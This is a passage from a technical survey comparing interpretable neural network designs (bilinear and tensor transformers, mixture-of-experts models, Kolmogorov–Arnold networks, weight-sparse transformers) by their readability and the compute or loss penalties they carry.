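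Extra data may not always close the gap, either. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks improved with more passes over the same data, while their bilinear networks sometimes didn't. This could matter to a lab short of new text. Their bilinear image models were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU ones at every depth from one to four layers. *Weight-Based Interpretability with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* describes a modified gate meant to remove such penalties, and reports performance competitive with the best standard activation functions.

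A developer could also convert an existing model to use bilinear layers. Swish has a more general form, $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, in which $\beta = 1$ gives the usual function and $\beta = 0$ gives $z/2$, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in the open model TinyLlama-1.1B during the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change.

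The 0.05-nat increase in loss is substantial. By the Chinchilla law, training a model of TinyLlama's size on about 1 trillion tokens, instead of the 3 trillion its developers used, would raise its loss by the same amount. But the figure probably overstates how much the architecture itself hurts performance. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training used, they tried only one schedule, and the gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

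### Replacing attention as well

A transformer with bilinear MLP layers still isn't a polynomial, because the softmax in attention uses exponentials. Bilinear attention removes the softmax and instead has each head compute two tables of relevance scores between tokens and multiply them entry by entry. Researchers call a model with both changes a tensor transformer, after the multi-dimensional arrays of coefficients (tensors) that describe it.

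Logan Riggs, a co-author of the work on comparing networks, ran the largest test so far. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, covering every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and counted the batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed slightly more batches, and the full tensor transformer, which uses both bilinear components, needed about 4 percent more than the standard model. Riggs estimates that the tensor transformer's true efficiency is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than the standard model's.

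The range is wide for good reasons:

- **Kernels.** Softmax attention ran much faster, because it has a highly optimised kernel and bilinear attention doesn't. Riggs set this aside by assuming that every step takes the same time.
- **Parameters.** The second table of scores gave the models with bilinear attention about 10 percent more parameters. If compute grows in proportion to parameters and data, 10 percent more of one and 4 percent more of the other come to a multiplier of about 1.14.
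- **Tuning.** The training recipe came from a project that had optimised it for softmax attention in models the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. At around that size, the tensor versions did much worse.

The last point makes the trend with size hard to interpret. Riggs suspects that the penalty appears to fall as models grow because the recipe favoured softmax most at the size it was made for. Testing this against a real decline would require tuning both designs at several sizes and fitting a scaling law to each. For the same reason, a multiplier of 1.06 or 1.14 at these sizes is weak evidence about the multiplier at the frontier.

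Bilinear attention could eventually save compute on long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so it takes about $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ tokens and a head of width $d$. Without the softmax, the model can multiply its matrices in a different order, which takes only about $n d^3$ operations. This is fewer when $n$ is greater than $d^2$, or about 16,000 tokens for a typical head width of 128. At a million tokens, the saving for that width is roughly 60-fold.

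The drawback is that the table of scores in bilinear attention can have a rank of at most $d^2$, so it can hold at most $d^2$ independent patterns, while softmax attention has no such limit. The limit begins to matter at 16,000 tokens, the same length at which the saving starts. Riggs's runs don't show how much worse a model would do on very long texts.

### Easier to analyse, but not yet understood

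A capability loss of only a few percent suggests that the design may not constrain the model much. Bilinear layers limit how a model combines its inputs, but they don't limit superposition, so the model can still pack many features into the same directions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, claims only that the algebra gives researchers a description that exposes the structure of a model's computation, which they still have to interpret.

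Eigenvectors don't reliably have a single meaning. Pearce and colleagues examined the eigenvectors for the output "swim" in a one-layer story model. The strongest positive one responded to phrases like "love to", but also to people putting on clothes, since "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". They expect such mixtures to be common in language models, where only a few of the many possible inputs are present at once. The eigenvectors for one output also have to be perpendicular to each other, and there is no reason to expect this of a model's real concepts.

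An informal experiment from 2026 seems to support the view that bilinear networks learn cleaner circuits. It compared single-layer bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks on toy tasks that all three solved. One task was to name the next node in a ring of 400. Repeatedly applying each network's table of predicted probabilities gave the right node for about 80 steps with the bilinear network, 50 with SwiGLU and fewer than 5 with ReLU.

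However, this result depends heavily on how confident each network's predictions were, and a more confident network doesn't necessarily have a simpler mechanism. On another task, addition modulo 97, the ReLU network used only five to seven frequencies, while the bilinear network used nearly the full range. The bilinear solution was treated as cleaner because it was closer to the textbook method, but the ReLU solution might well be easier to explain because it uses fewer frequencies.

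Riggs, who advocates tensor transformers, reported in 2026 that reverse-engineering even small ones was still very hard, and that he couldn't yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small. He therefore doesn't present them as a safe alternative to ordinary models, but recommends them to people who already study small models, since the algebra removes some obstacles and the layers closely resemble the SwiGLU layers of current large models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues likewise argue that these models would be useful as test beds even if no frontier lab ever adopted them.

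Ordinary models may also become easier to analyse through their weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of an ordinary four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many very simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input, and so that the output stays about the same even when an adversary chooses which of the others to switch off. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles, and the team used them to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. Sharkey, who proposed bilinear layers three years earlier, is a co-author. The decomposition is learned and therefore approximate, whereas the algebra of a bilinear layer is exact. However, the decomposition requires no extra compute when training the model itself. If it works on much larger models, there will be less reason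 to accept even a 6 percent penalty for bilinear layers.

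## Mixture-of-experts models

Bilinear layers use slightly more compute than ordinary ones. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers use less, which is why labs adopted them. If MoE layers are also easier to interpret, then at least one interpretable design saves compute at frontier scale.

### How routing works

An MoE layer replaces the MLP layer of a transformer block with many separate MLPs, called experts. A small matrix, the router, selects a few of them for each token:

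1. The router multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by its matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and drops the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
4. The selected experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs with these weights.

Suppose four experts get the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. Only the first two experts run. The softmax of their scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$.

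A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. For example, a block with eight experts of 10 million parameters each, plus 5 million for attention, has 85 million parameters in total. If each token is routed to two experts, only 25 million are active, and the computation per token depends on that smaller number.

Training can also leave a router that sends nearly everything to a few experts. To prevent this, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

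$$\alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $e$, $P_e$ is the average probability the router assigns to it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With eight experts, the penalty is $\alpha$ if all are used equally and $8\alpha$ if one gets everything.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes MoE as the dominant choice for scaling language models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) lists Qwen3, Mixtral and Google's Gemini among the models that use it. The number of experts has also grown. Mixtral-8x7B sends each token to 2 of 8 experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, sends each token to 8 of 128.

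### How much compute it saves

Splitting each expert into smaller ones gives the router more combinations to choose from without increasing the number of active parameters. With 8 experts and 2 active per token, there are 28 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, 8 of the 32 are active, and there are about 10.5 million combinations.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, measured the benefit in more than 100 training runs. They defined granularity $G$ as the number of pieces into which a standard-sized expert is cut, and fitted

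$$L = 0.47 + \left(\frac{2.1}{G^{0.58}} + 18.1\right)\frac{1}{N^{0.115}} + \frac{30.8}{D^{0.147}}$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For their largest model, with 3.7 billion parameters, raising $G$ from 1 to 16 lowers the predicted loss by about 0.13 nats.

An earlier study predicted that dense models would overtake MoE models at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues attributed that prediction to the study's use of a fixed amount of training text, which leaves large MoE models undertrained. They estimate that when compute is split optimally between model size and training text for both designs, a dense model needs 20 times the compute to match an MoE model trained with $10^{20}$ operations, and more than 40 times at $10^{25}$.

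The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest model they trained used fewer than 100 million parameters per token, and their fitted floor of 0.47 nats is far below the Chinchilla law's 1.69 (though the two studies used different text). *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a smaller advantage of just over 7 times at $10^{22}$ operations, for a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active and a granularity of 12. It also finds that the advantage grows with compute, but that granularity has a best value beyond which finer experts stop helping. Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate of only 2 times. These figures are for different configurations, so they need not agree, but they all imply a compute multiplier below 1.

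*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduces PEER, the most extreme version so far. One PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron, and each token uses 128 of them. Scoring a million experts for every token would be too slow, so the router splits its query in half and compares each half with 1,024 short keys. Each expert corresponds to one pair of keys, so the router can find the best experts by combining only the top matches for each half.

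He replaced only the middle MLP layer of each model. At $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, the modified model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.6, compared with 23.8 for the dense model and 21.4 for a model with an ordinary 128-expert MoE layer. Interpolating between He's two dense models gives an estimate that a dense model would need about 1.9 times the compute to reach 20.6.

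### What it costs in memory and communication

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, but their main drawback is the memory they need. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 60 gigabytes, compared with 6 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that making a model sparser lowers the achievable loss at every compute budget but also raises the best total size. A lab that considered only operation counts would therefore keep adding experts until it ran out of memory.

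Large MoE models spread their experts over many chips, so tokens must be sent to the chip that holds their expert and back. Finer experts can increase this traffic, and they need a larger router. In a block with a residual stream of width 256 and 4,096 small experts, the router has about 1.05 million weights, while the other weights a token uses total 0.79 million. Krajewski and colleagues saw performance decline in such a configuration. In another small model, a granularity of 8 performed better than 16 when compared by wall-clock time, because routing took too long at 16. The router's share shrinks as the residual stream gets wider, so larger models can use finer experts efficiently.

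### Whether the experts are readable

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), which predates today's large MoE models, argued that such models suit interpretability research because each input passes through an identifiable subset of the weights. It gave examples of experts that mostly received punctuation, verbs or proper names.

Superposition offers a theoretical reason to expect this. A dense model packs rarely used features into shared dimensions because it has to compute every dimension for every token. A router lets an MoE model use some dimensions only when they are needed. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network stored more than one feature per dimension. MoE networks with the same total number of parameters stored close to one, and the figure moved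 closer to one as the number of experts increased.

The toy MoE networks had cleaner features, but the dense network of equal total size still had lower loss at every setting, by 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. MoE models outperform dense ones in practice because labs compare them at equal compute. Chaudhari and colleagues also show that an MoE could avoid superposition entirely by giving every combination of active features its own expert, but this would take about 75 million experts for 100 features with five active at a time.

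Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons in each of 12 language models. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron dedicated to that concept. A single neuron often came close to the best possible score in MoE models, but usually didn't in dense models. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. MoE models that used a smaller share of their experts also did better.

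The test favours MoE models in two ways. It scored each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. It also compared the best layer of a dense model with the best single expert from any layer of an MoE model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that means choosing from 6,144 candidates instead of 48. Sparser models tend to have more experts, so this selection could also account for some of the trend.

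Herbst and colleagues then gave each whole expert a one-sentence label. A language model wrote the label from the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most, and a second model used the label to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where it wasn't. For most experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8. That is good but less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Many labels describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing chemical suffixes.

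They also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the labelled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. OLMoE activates only 8 of 64 experts, so this mainly confirms that the router selected the labelled expert, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The router left an expert out on 80 percent of the sentences written for other experts, which is no better than chance.

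An accurate label may describe only a small part of what an expert does. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since an MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. They counted an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20 percent of the positive contributions on average. Between 57 and 62 percent of features had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts shared almost no features.

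So experts do specialize. In layer 30, one mainly handled Java and Android code, another front-end web code, and another geography and weather. But the same figures imply that each expert in that layer dominated about 9,000 features on average, so a label like "Java and Android" is accurate but broad.

Other measurements are less favourable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) examined the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15 percent of the experts clearly had a single meaning, 8 percent turned one kind of concept into another, and 12 percent were "garbage collectors" for common tokens and tokenizer artifacts.

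### Designs altered to make experts readable

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to get single-meaning experts by using many very small ones, about 250,000 per layer according to an online explanation of *Monet*. As in PEER, they combine two short lists, so 512 half-experts of one kind and 512 of another give 262,144 pairs without storing each pair separately. They wanted each expert to handle something as specific as one area of biology or one programming language, so that a developer could remove a capability by switching off its experts.

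*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X. An MoE layer is mathematically one very wide MLP layer in which most neurons are off, but in an ordinary MoE, nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert are on. MoE-X's experts use ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero for negative inputs, and its router differs from the usual one by picking the experts it estimates would have the fewest active neurons. In a chess model, ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

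Yang and colleagues used chess because researchers can check neurons against the true state of the board. They trained eight-layer models with equal numbers of active parameters on written game records. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how much of the board researchers can recover from the neurons together.

| Eight-layer chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
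|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Dense, gated (GEGLU) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly identical, so all of these designs give up almost no capability at this size. More surprisingly, an ordinary MoE scored higher than the dense model on readability, while Monet and PEER, which have far more experts, scored lower. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the paired keys, which prevent the experts from being chosen independently. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it comes from the designers of a rival model and scores neurons, whereas the claim made for Monet is about experts. But it is evidence against the idea that smaller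 experts are automatically more readable.

Most of MoE-X's own gain came from the ReLU neurons, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 with the usual router. The new router added only 0.011.

On web text, the small version of MoE-X, with 180 million active parameters, had a perplexity of 19.4, about 0.06 nats worse than the 18.4 of an ordinary MoE of the same size. A dense model had a perplexity of 22.8, but at 124 million parameters it is too small to be a fair baseline. At 555 million active parameters, MoE-X was about 0.04 nats better than the ordinary MoE on web text and slightly worse on two of the other three tests. Yang and colleagues also had a language model explain 1,000 neurons and use the explanations to predict when the neurons fired. On this measure, the small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, and the larger one did better.

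*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes where experts write instead of how many neurons they use. In an ordinary MoE, every selected expert adds to all entries of the output, so even specialised experts overwrite each other. In the paper's design, MoWE, each of 768 experts reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 entries. The router selects 38 experts per token.

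The models had 19 layers and were trained on 10 billion tokens of science text and code. A language model described each entry of the layer's output and scored the description on new passages. To penalise vague descriptions, each set of passages was also tested with a description borrowed from another entry. A score of 0 means the right description did no better than the borrowed one, and 1 means a perfect fit.

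| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| MoWE | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary MoE | 364 million | 2.220 | 0.268 |

The ordinary MoE had the lowest loss and the least readable output, which was no more readable than after a random rotation of its axes. This is consistent with the chess result, because Yang and colleagues studied neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues studied the experts' outputs. It shows that routing alone doesn't always make a layer's output easier to read.

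MoWE beat the dense model, but the dense model's MLP layers had been narrowed to match compute. They had only 455 neurons for a residual stream of width 768, when the standard is about four times the stream's width. The ordinary MoE is the better baseline, and MoWE trailed it by 0.2 nats, though it used 3 percent less compute per token and 25 percent fewer parameters. That is a real loss of capability, and a sparse autoencoder on the dense model gave nearly the same readability (0.489) without it.

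MoWE also lets people edit the readable entries directly. Mankash and colleagues used 15 entries to build a detector that caught 99 of 100 requests about explosives and wrongly flagged 8 of 100 harmless ones. When they added fixed values to seven entries, the next word became the start of a refusal in all 99 cases. The same method produced no new refusals in the dense model. They checked only the next word, not the rest of the answer.

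### Whether labs already have an interpretable architecture

Herbst and colleagues conclude that MoE models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level". If so, labs have already adopted an interpretable architecture and saved money by doing so.

A routing record shows which experts ran, not what they computed. Dividing Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters among its 48 layers of 128 experts gives nearly 5 million per expert. Each expert is a small dense network and is hard to interpret for the same reasons as a large one. Attention and the residual stream are also the same as in a dense transformer. Nothing in the design forces an expert to be understandable, so a standard MoE isn't interpretable by design in the sense that MoE-X or MoWE is.

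Single experts may also be the wrong unit to interpret. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that functions arise from many experts working together across layers, and a claim that sparsity spreads knowledge out even more. The title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) attributes single meanings to the routes tokens take through the model rather than to experts. But choosing 8 experts from 128 allows 1.4 trillion combinations in just one layer, which makes the routes too numerous to list. Knowing which expert ran is still useful for control, since other work cited in *Knowledge Localization* reliably steered models by switching off individual experts.

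Load balancing also makes experts harder to interpret. Topics are not equally common in text. If each of 128 experts has to take a similar share of the tokens, an expert for a rare topic must also handle unrelated material, and a common topic must be split among several experts. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such conflict in their toy networks, where specialised experts were still used about equally often. However, all the features in those networks were equally common, which removes the source of the conflict.

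The penalty's harm depends on how developers apply it. If they balance the load within each small batch, a batch containing only computer code has to be spread over all the experts. If they balance it over a much larger batch, the code experts can process the code and other experts can process other text. *Knowledge Localization* cites evidence that experts specialise more under this looser rule, so developers may be able to reduce the harm while keeping loads balanced.

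If the sevenfold estimate is right, a readable design with a tax of 3 against a dense model has a tax of about 21 against an MoE. Some researchers are trying to combine readable designs with routing. The ParityTransformer has a hierarchical bottleneck based on MoE routing, and another proposal is to build experts from sparse weights.

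## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned function of one variable, which a person can plot. The nodes only add up their inputs. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design for small problems in science and mathematics, and other researchers soon tried it as a more readable replacement for the MLP layer.

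### Curves in place of weights

With inputs $x_i$, a KAN layer computes each output as

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

where $\phi_{j,i}$ is the curve on the connection from input $i$ to output $j$. Each curve has the form

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\text{swish}(x) + w_s \sum_m c_m B_m(x)$$

The functions $B_m$ are smooth bumps, each covering a small part of the input range, and the coefficients $c_m$ set their heights. Together they form a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The number of intervals $G$ sets how much detail the curve can have, and $k$ is the degree of the pieces, usually 3.

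*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) counts $G + k + 3$ parameters per KAN connection, which is 9 when $G$ and $k$ are both 3. An MLP layer with four inputs and three outputs has 15 parameters (12 weights and 3 biases). A KAN layer of the same shape has $12 \times 9 + 3 = 111$ parameters and needs about 204 arithmetic operations per connection, compared with 2 for the MLP.

The design is named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to write any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. In principle, then, a network whose nodes only add can still represent any such function. But the one-variable functions may be too jagged to learn, so researchers had long considered the theorem useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues used more layers than the theorem requires, hoping that smooth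 functions would then be enough.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can learn a roundabout way to do even a simple operation. To multiply $x$ by $y$, one trained network used the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2 + y^2)$, which takes two layers. A bilinear layer can compute the same product with one neuron.

### Reading a formula from a trained network

Liu and colleagues showed how to recover a formula from data generated by $f(x,y) = e^{\sin(\pi x) + y^2}$:

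1. Train a KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. Add a penalty to the loss that pushes most of the 15 curves towards zero.
2. Delete the hidden nodes whose curves have nearly vanished. One node remains, with three curves.
3. Plot the curves. They look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential, so replace each with that function, stretched and shifted to fit.
4. Train only the stretches and shifts. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which confirms the guess.

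The network then gives the formula $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

This example is about as favourable as possible, because both inputs have a known meaning and three simple curves can express the answer exactly. In a problem from condensed-matter physics, the true boundary between two phases was $E + e^p = \lambda \cosh p$, but the automatic procedure returned a long formula of nested sines, arctangents and exponentials. This formula was 97.1 percent accurate but looked nothing like the true one. A user who guessed that $p$ entered through a cosh could get a shorter formula of similar accuracy. Even with only three relevant variables, getting a readable formula depended on someone knowing what to look for.

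### The claims of 2024 and the tests that followed

*KAN* claimed that if smooth curves can express the target function, a KAN's error should fall as $N^{-4}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, however many inputs the function has. Doubling the parameters would then cut the error 16-fold. On five invented functions of 1 to 100 variables, KANs came close to this rate, while MLPs improved slowly and then levelled off.

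On one differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had a hundredth of the squared error of an MLP with about 10,000. On a problem in knot theory with 17 inputs, a KAN with about 200 parameters was 81.6 percent accurate, compared with 78.0 percent for a Google DeepMind network with 300,000. But a lab at Georgia Tech soon found that an MLP with 60 parameters reached 80 percent, so most of the apparent reduction in parameters came from comparing the KAN with an oversized baseline. On equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well.

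Liu and colleagues said that KANs usually trained 10 times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters, and that they had not tried hard to make KANs faster. They left open whether the fast scaling would carry over to tasks such as language modelling. There is good reason to doubt it, because the exponent of 4 describes how fast a network approaches an exact formula, and nobody expects to find one for text.

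The scaling advantage has not held up well even on scientific problems. *KANO* (2025) cites later work in which KANs and well-trained MLPs scaled comparably on differential equations. KANs may still represent some functions much more compactly than MLPs. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), converting a KAN of width $W$ into an MLP by a known construction raises the number of parameters per layer from about $GW^2$ to about $G^2W^4$. This is an upper limit, because a smaller equivalent MLP may exist.

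Yu and colleagues ran the most useful general comparison of KANs and MLPs. They trained small networks with one to four hidden layers and matched the two architectures by number of parameters or number of operations.

| Type of task | Datasets | Better network |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 8 | MLP on all |
| Standard machine-learning datasets | 8 | MLP on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Audio | 2 | MLP on both |
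| Text classification | 2 | MLP on 1, no consistent winner on 1 |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN on 7 |
| Formulas, equal operations | 8 | KAN on 2, MLP on 1, about equal on 5 |

MLPs with spline curves as activation functions matched or beat KANs on every formula tested. The advantage of KANs therefore came from having learnable curves. Putting a separate curve on every connection, which is meant to make the network easier to interpret, did not improve accuracy.

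Another early claim was that KANs don't forget old tasks when they learn new ones, because changing one part of a learned curve leaves the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues had shown this on a one-dimensional function with five peaks. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn. Afterwards, the KANs got none of the digits in the first two groups right, while MLPs with 400,000 parameters still got 74 and 65 percent right.

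More recent tests on small problems have had mixed results. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared KANs and MLPs on 12 datasets of structured records. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took over 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely needed more than five seconds.

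### Why splines suit graphics processors badly

Splines are hard to compute efficiently on graphics processors, which are fastest at large, uniform operations. The standard method computes each basis function recursively from simpler ones, and only a few are nonzero for any given input. Each connection also has its own curve, so the processor can't apply one function to a large batch of numbers.

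Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, first put ordinary KAN layers into an image transformer, which then performed poorly on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their replacement for the spline is a ratio of two polynomials:

$$F(x) = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_5x^5}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}$$

The absolute value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Evaluating this function takes 21 operations instead of 204. Yang and Wang also divided the inputs into a few groups. Connections from the same group share one curve, and each connection multiplies it by its own weight. They call this layer a group-rational KAN, or GR-KAN. Their largest model, with 87 million parameters, reached 82.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, 3.1 points above a standard image transformer of the same size.

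This success sacrificed most of the readability. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs would have 2.4 million separate curves in the original design, but it has only eight when eight groups are used. Yang and Wang describe the result as "a specialized MLP".

It was also far slower than its operation count suggested. Raffel and Chen (2025), in *FlashKAT*, measured training steps 102 to 123 times as long as those of ordinary image transformers with 6 to 87 million parameters. The delay came from updating the shared coefficients, not from arithmetic, since increasing the arithmetic in the rational functions eightfold didn't change the running time. Every position in every image contributes to the same few coefficients, and the processor's threads had to add their contributions one at a time. A rewritten kernel sped up training by up to 86.5 times. The model would still be slower than an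 ordinary transformer, but by tens of percent instead of a hundredfold.

### Language models with KAN layers

The best evidence on language comes from *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026). Its largest comparison used models of about 286 million parameters, trained on 1.32 billion tokens of web text. The SwiGLU baseline reached a loss of 0.846 bits per byte of text, and the better of two GR-KAN models reached 0.890. Assuming a typical average of 4.5 bytes per token, the gap is about 0.14 nats per token. The GR-KAN model was also slower, processing 290,000 tokens per second against the baseline's 508,000.

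Alves and Vicente later trained a GR-KAN model on twice as much text, with gentler settings. It reached 0.862, still short of the baseline's earlier result. If its speed was unchanged, it took about 3.5 times the baseline's training time. This figure is discouraging but rough, because there was one run of each kind and the longer run changed the learning rates as well as the amount of text. The extra time per token also reflects immature software, since the two designs need almost the same number of operations.

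These are GR-KAN models, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much capability is lost by giving each connection its own curve. The largest matched test of that design used models with about 125 million parameters and replaced each spline with a tiny neural network. After training on Wikipedia articles, the KAN model had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary transformer, a difference in loss of 0.23 nats. This result also comes from a single run.

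Alves and Vicente ran their most careful test at only 13.8 million parameters, with ten runs of each main design on a corpus of about 10 million words:

| MLP design | Loss |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 |
| Polynomial curves shared by groups | 3.781 |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 |
| GELU | 3.820 |

Both KAN variants performed better than the older GELU layer but worse than SwiGLU. On a test of English grammar, all four designs scored between 62.4 and 63.1 percent. Models with a separate curve for each connection did much worse, with losses about 0.25 nats higher. The spline version was somewhat smaller than the others, but a version of equal size that used tiny networks instead of splines also did much worse.

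Other reports are harder to use. For example, *Quantum Variational Activation Functions Empower Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares a quantum-inspired KAN version of GPT-2 with 41 million parameters to an ordinary version with 124 million, and states that one of its methods is impractical for very large models.

Nobody has measured how much capability a large KAN language model loses in exchange for interpretability. The loss could turn out to be small, since faster kernels would help and few people have tuned these models. But the small models with separate curves have clearly lost capability, and there is no fitted scaling law to show whether the loss grows with model size. Alves and Vicente say a credible claim about scale would need at least 10,000 training steps at 286 million parameters (they ran 2,520), repeated runs and several sizes in between.

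### Curves between inputs that have no names

Alves and Vicente also examined every curve in a spline-based language model with about 10 million parameters. Its six KAN layers each connect 384 inputs to 384 outputs, for a total of 884,736 curves. About 88 percent were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4 percent were inactive. Deleting the least active 20 to 25 percent caused almost no increase in loss, but an ordinary MLP could be pruned by a similar amount. Even a 25 percent cut would leave about 660,000 curves.

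The curves' simplicity is mostly a result of the design, so it is weak evidence that the model has learned something simple. Among the 50 most active curves in each layer, 93 percent closely fitted one of six standard formulas, most often a cubic. But these splines had only two intervals, which left little room for complicated shapes, and about 63 percent fitted even in an untrained network. When Alves and Vicente trained models with five intervals, the share fell to 19 percent, and with ten it fell to 13 percent. The extra intervals didn't lower the loss, so a KAN of this kind may as well use simple curves.

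A curve's shape is also of limited use when nobody knows what its input and output represent. In the knot problem, each input was a named mathematical quantity, so a curve showed how the answer depended on that quantity. In a transformer, a curve might map entry 217 of the residual stream to entry 54. The curve describes that relationship exactly, but neither entry has a known meaning. Superposition makes this worse, because a feature spread over 100 entries acts through 100 curves for every output, and the output node adds those curves' values to the values from all its other inputs.

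One reason to hope for better is that a KAN layer applies its learned curves to each entry of the residual stream separately, so rotating the stream would change the computation. This might lead training to align features with single entries, as SoLU was meant to do with neurons. Alves and Vicente measured the shapes of the curves, not the meanings of the entries, so their audit doesn't show whether this happens.

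Nobody appears to have explained any behaviour of a language model by reading its KAN curves. A model the size of GPT-2 small, with a curve in place of every MLP weight, would start with about 57 million curves. In the toy example, only three curves were left to read because the penalty had removed the other connections.

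## Weight-sparse transformers

Removing most of the connections in a transformer with ordinary weights can also make it easier to understand. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For some simple behaviours, they could map the complete circuit down to individual neurons and weights. However, the models are extremely expensive to train and run.

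### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues used a small GPT-2-style transformer, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, which they call channels. They trained it on Python code written by GPT-4 models. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because each training step updates all the weights before the next cut.

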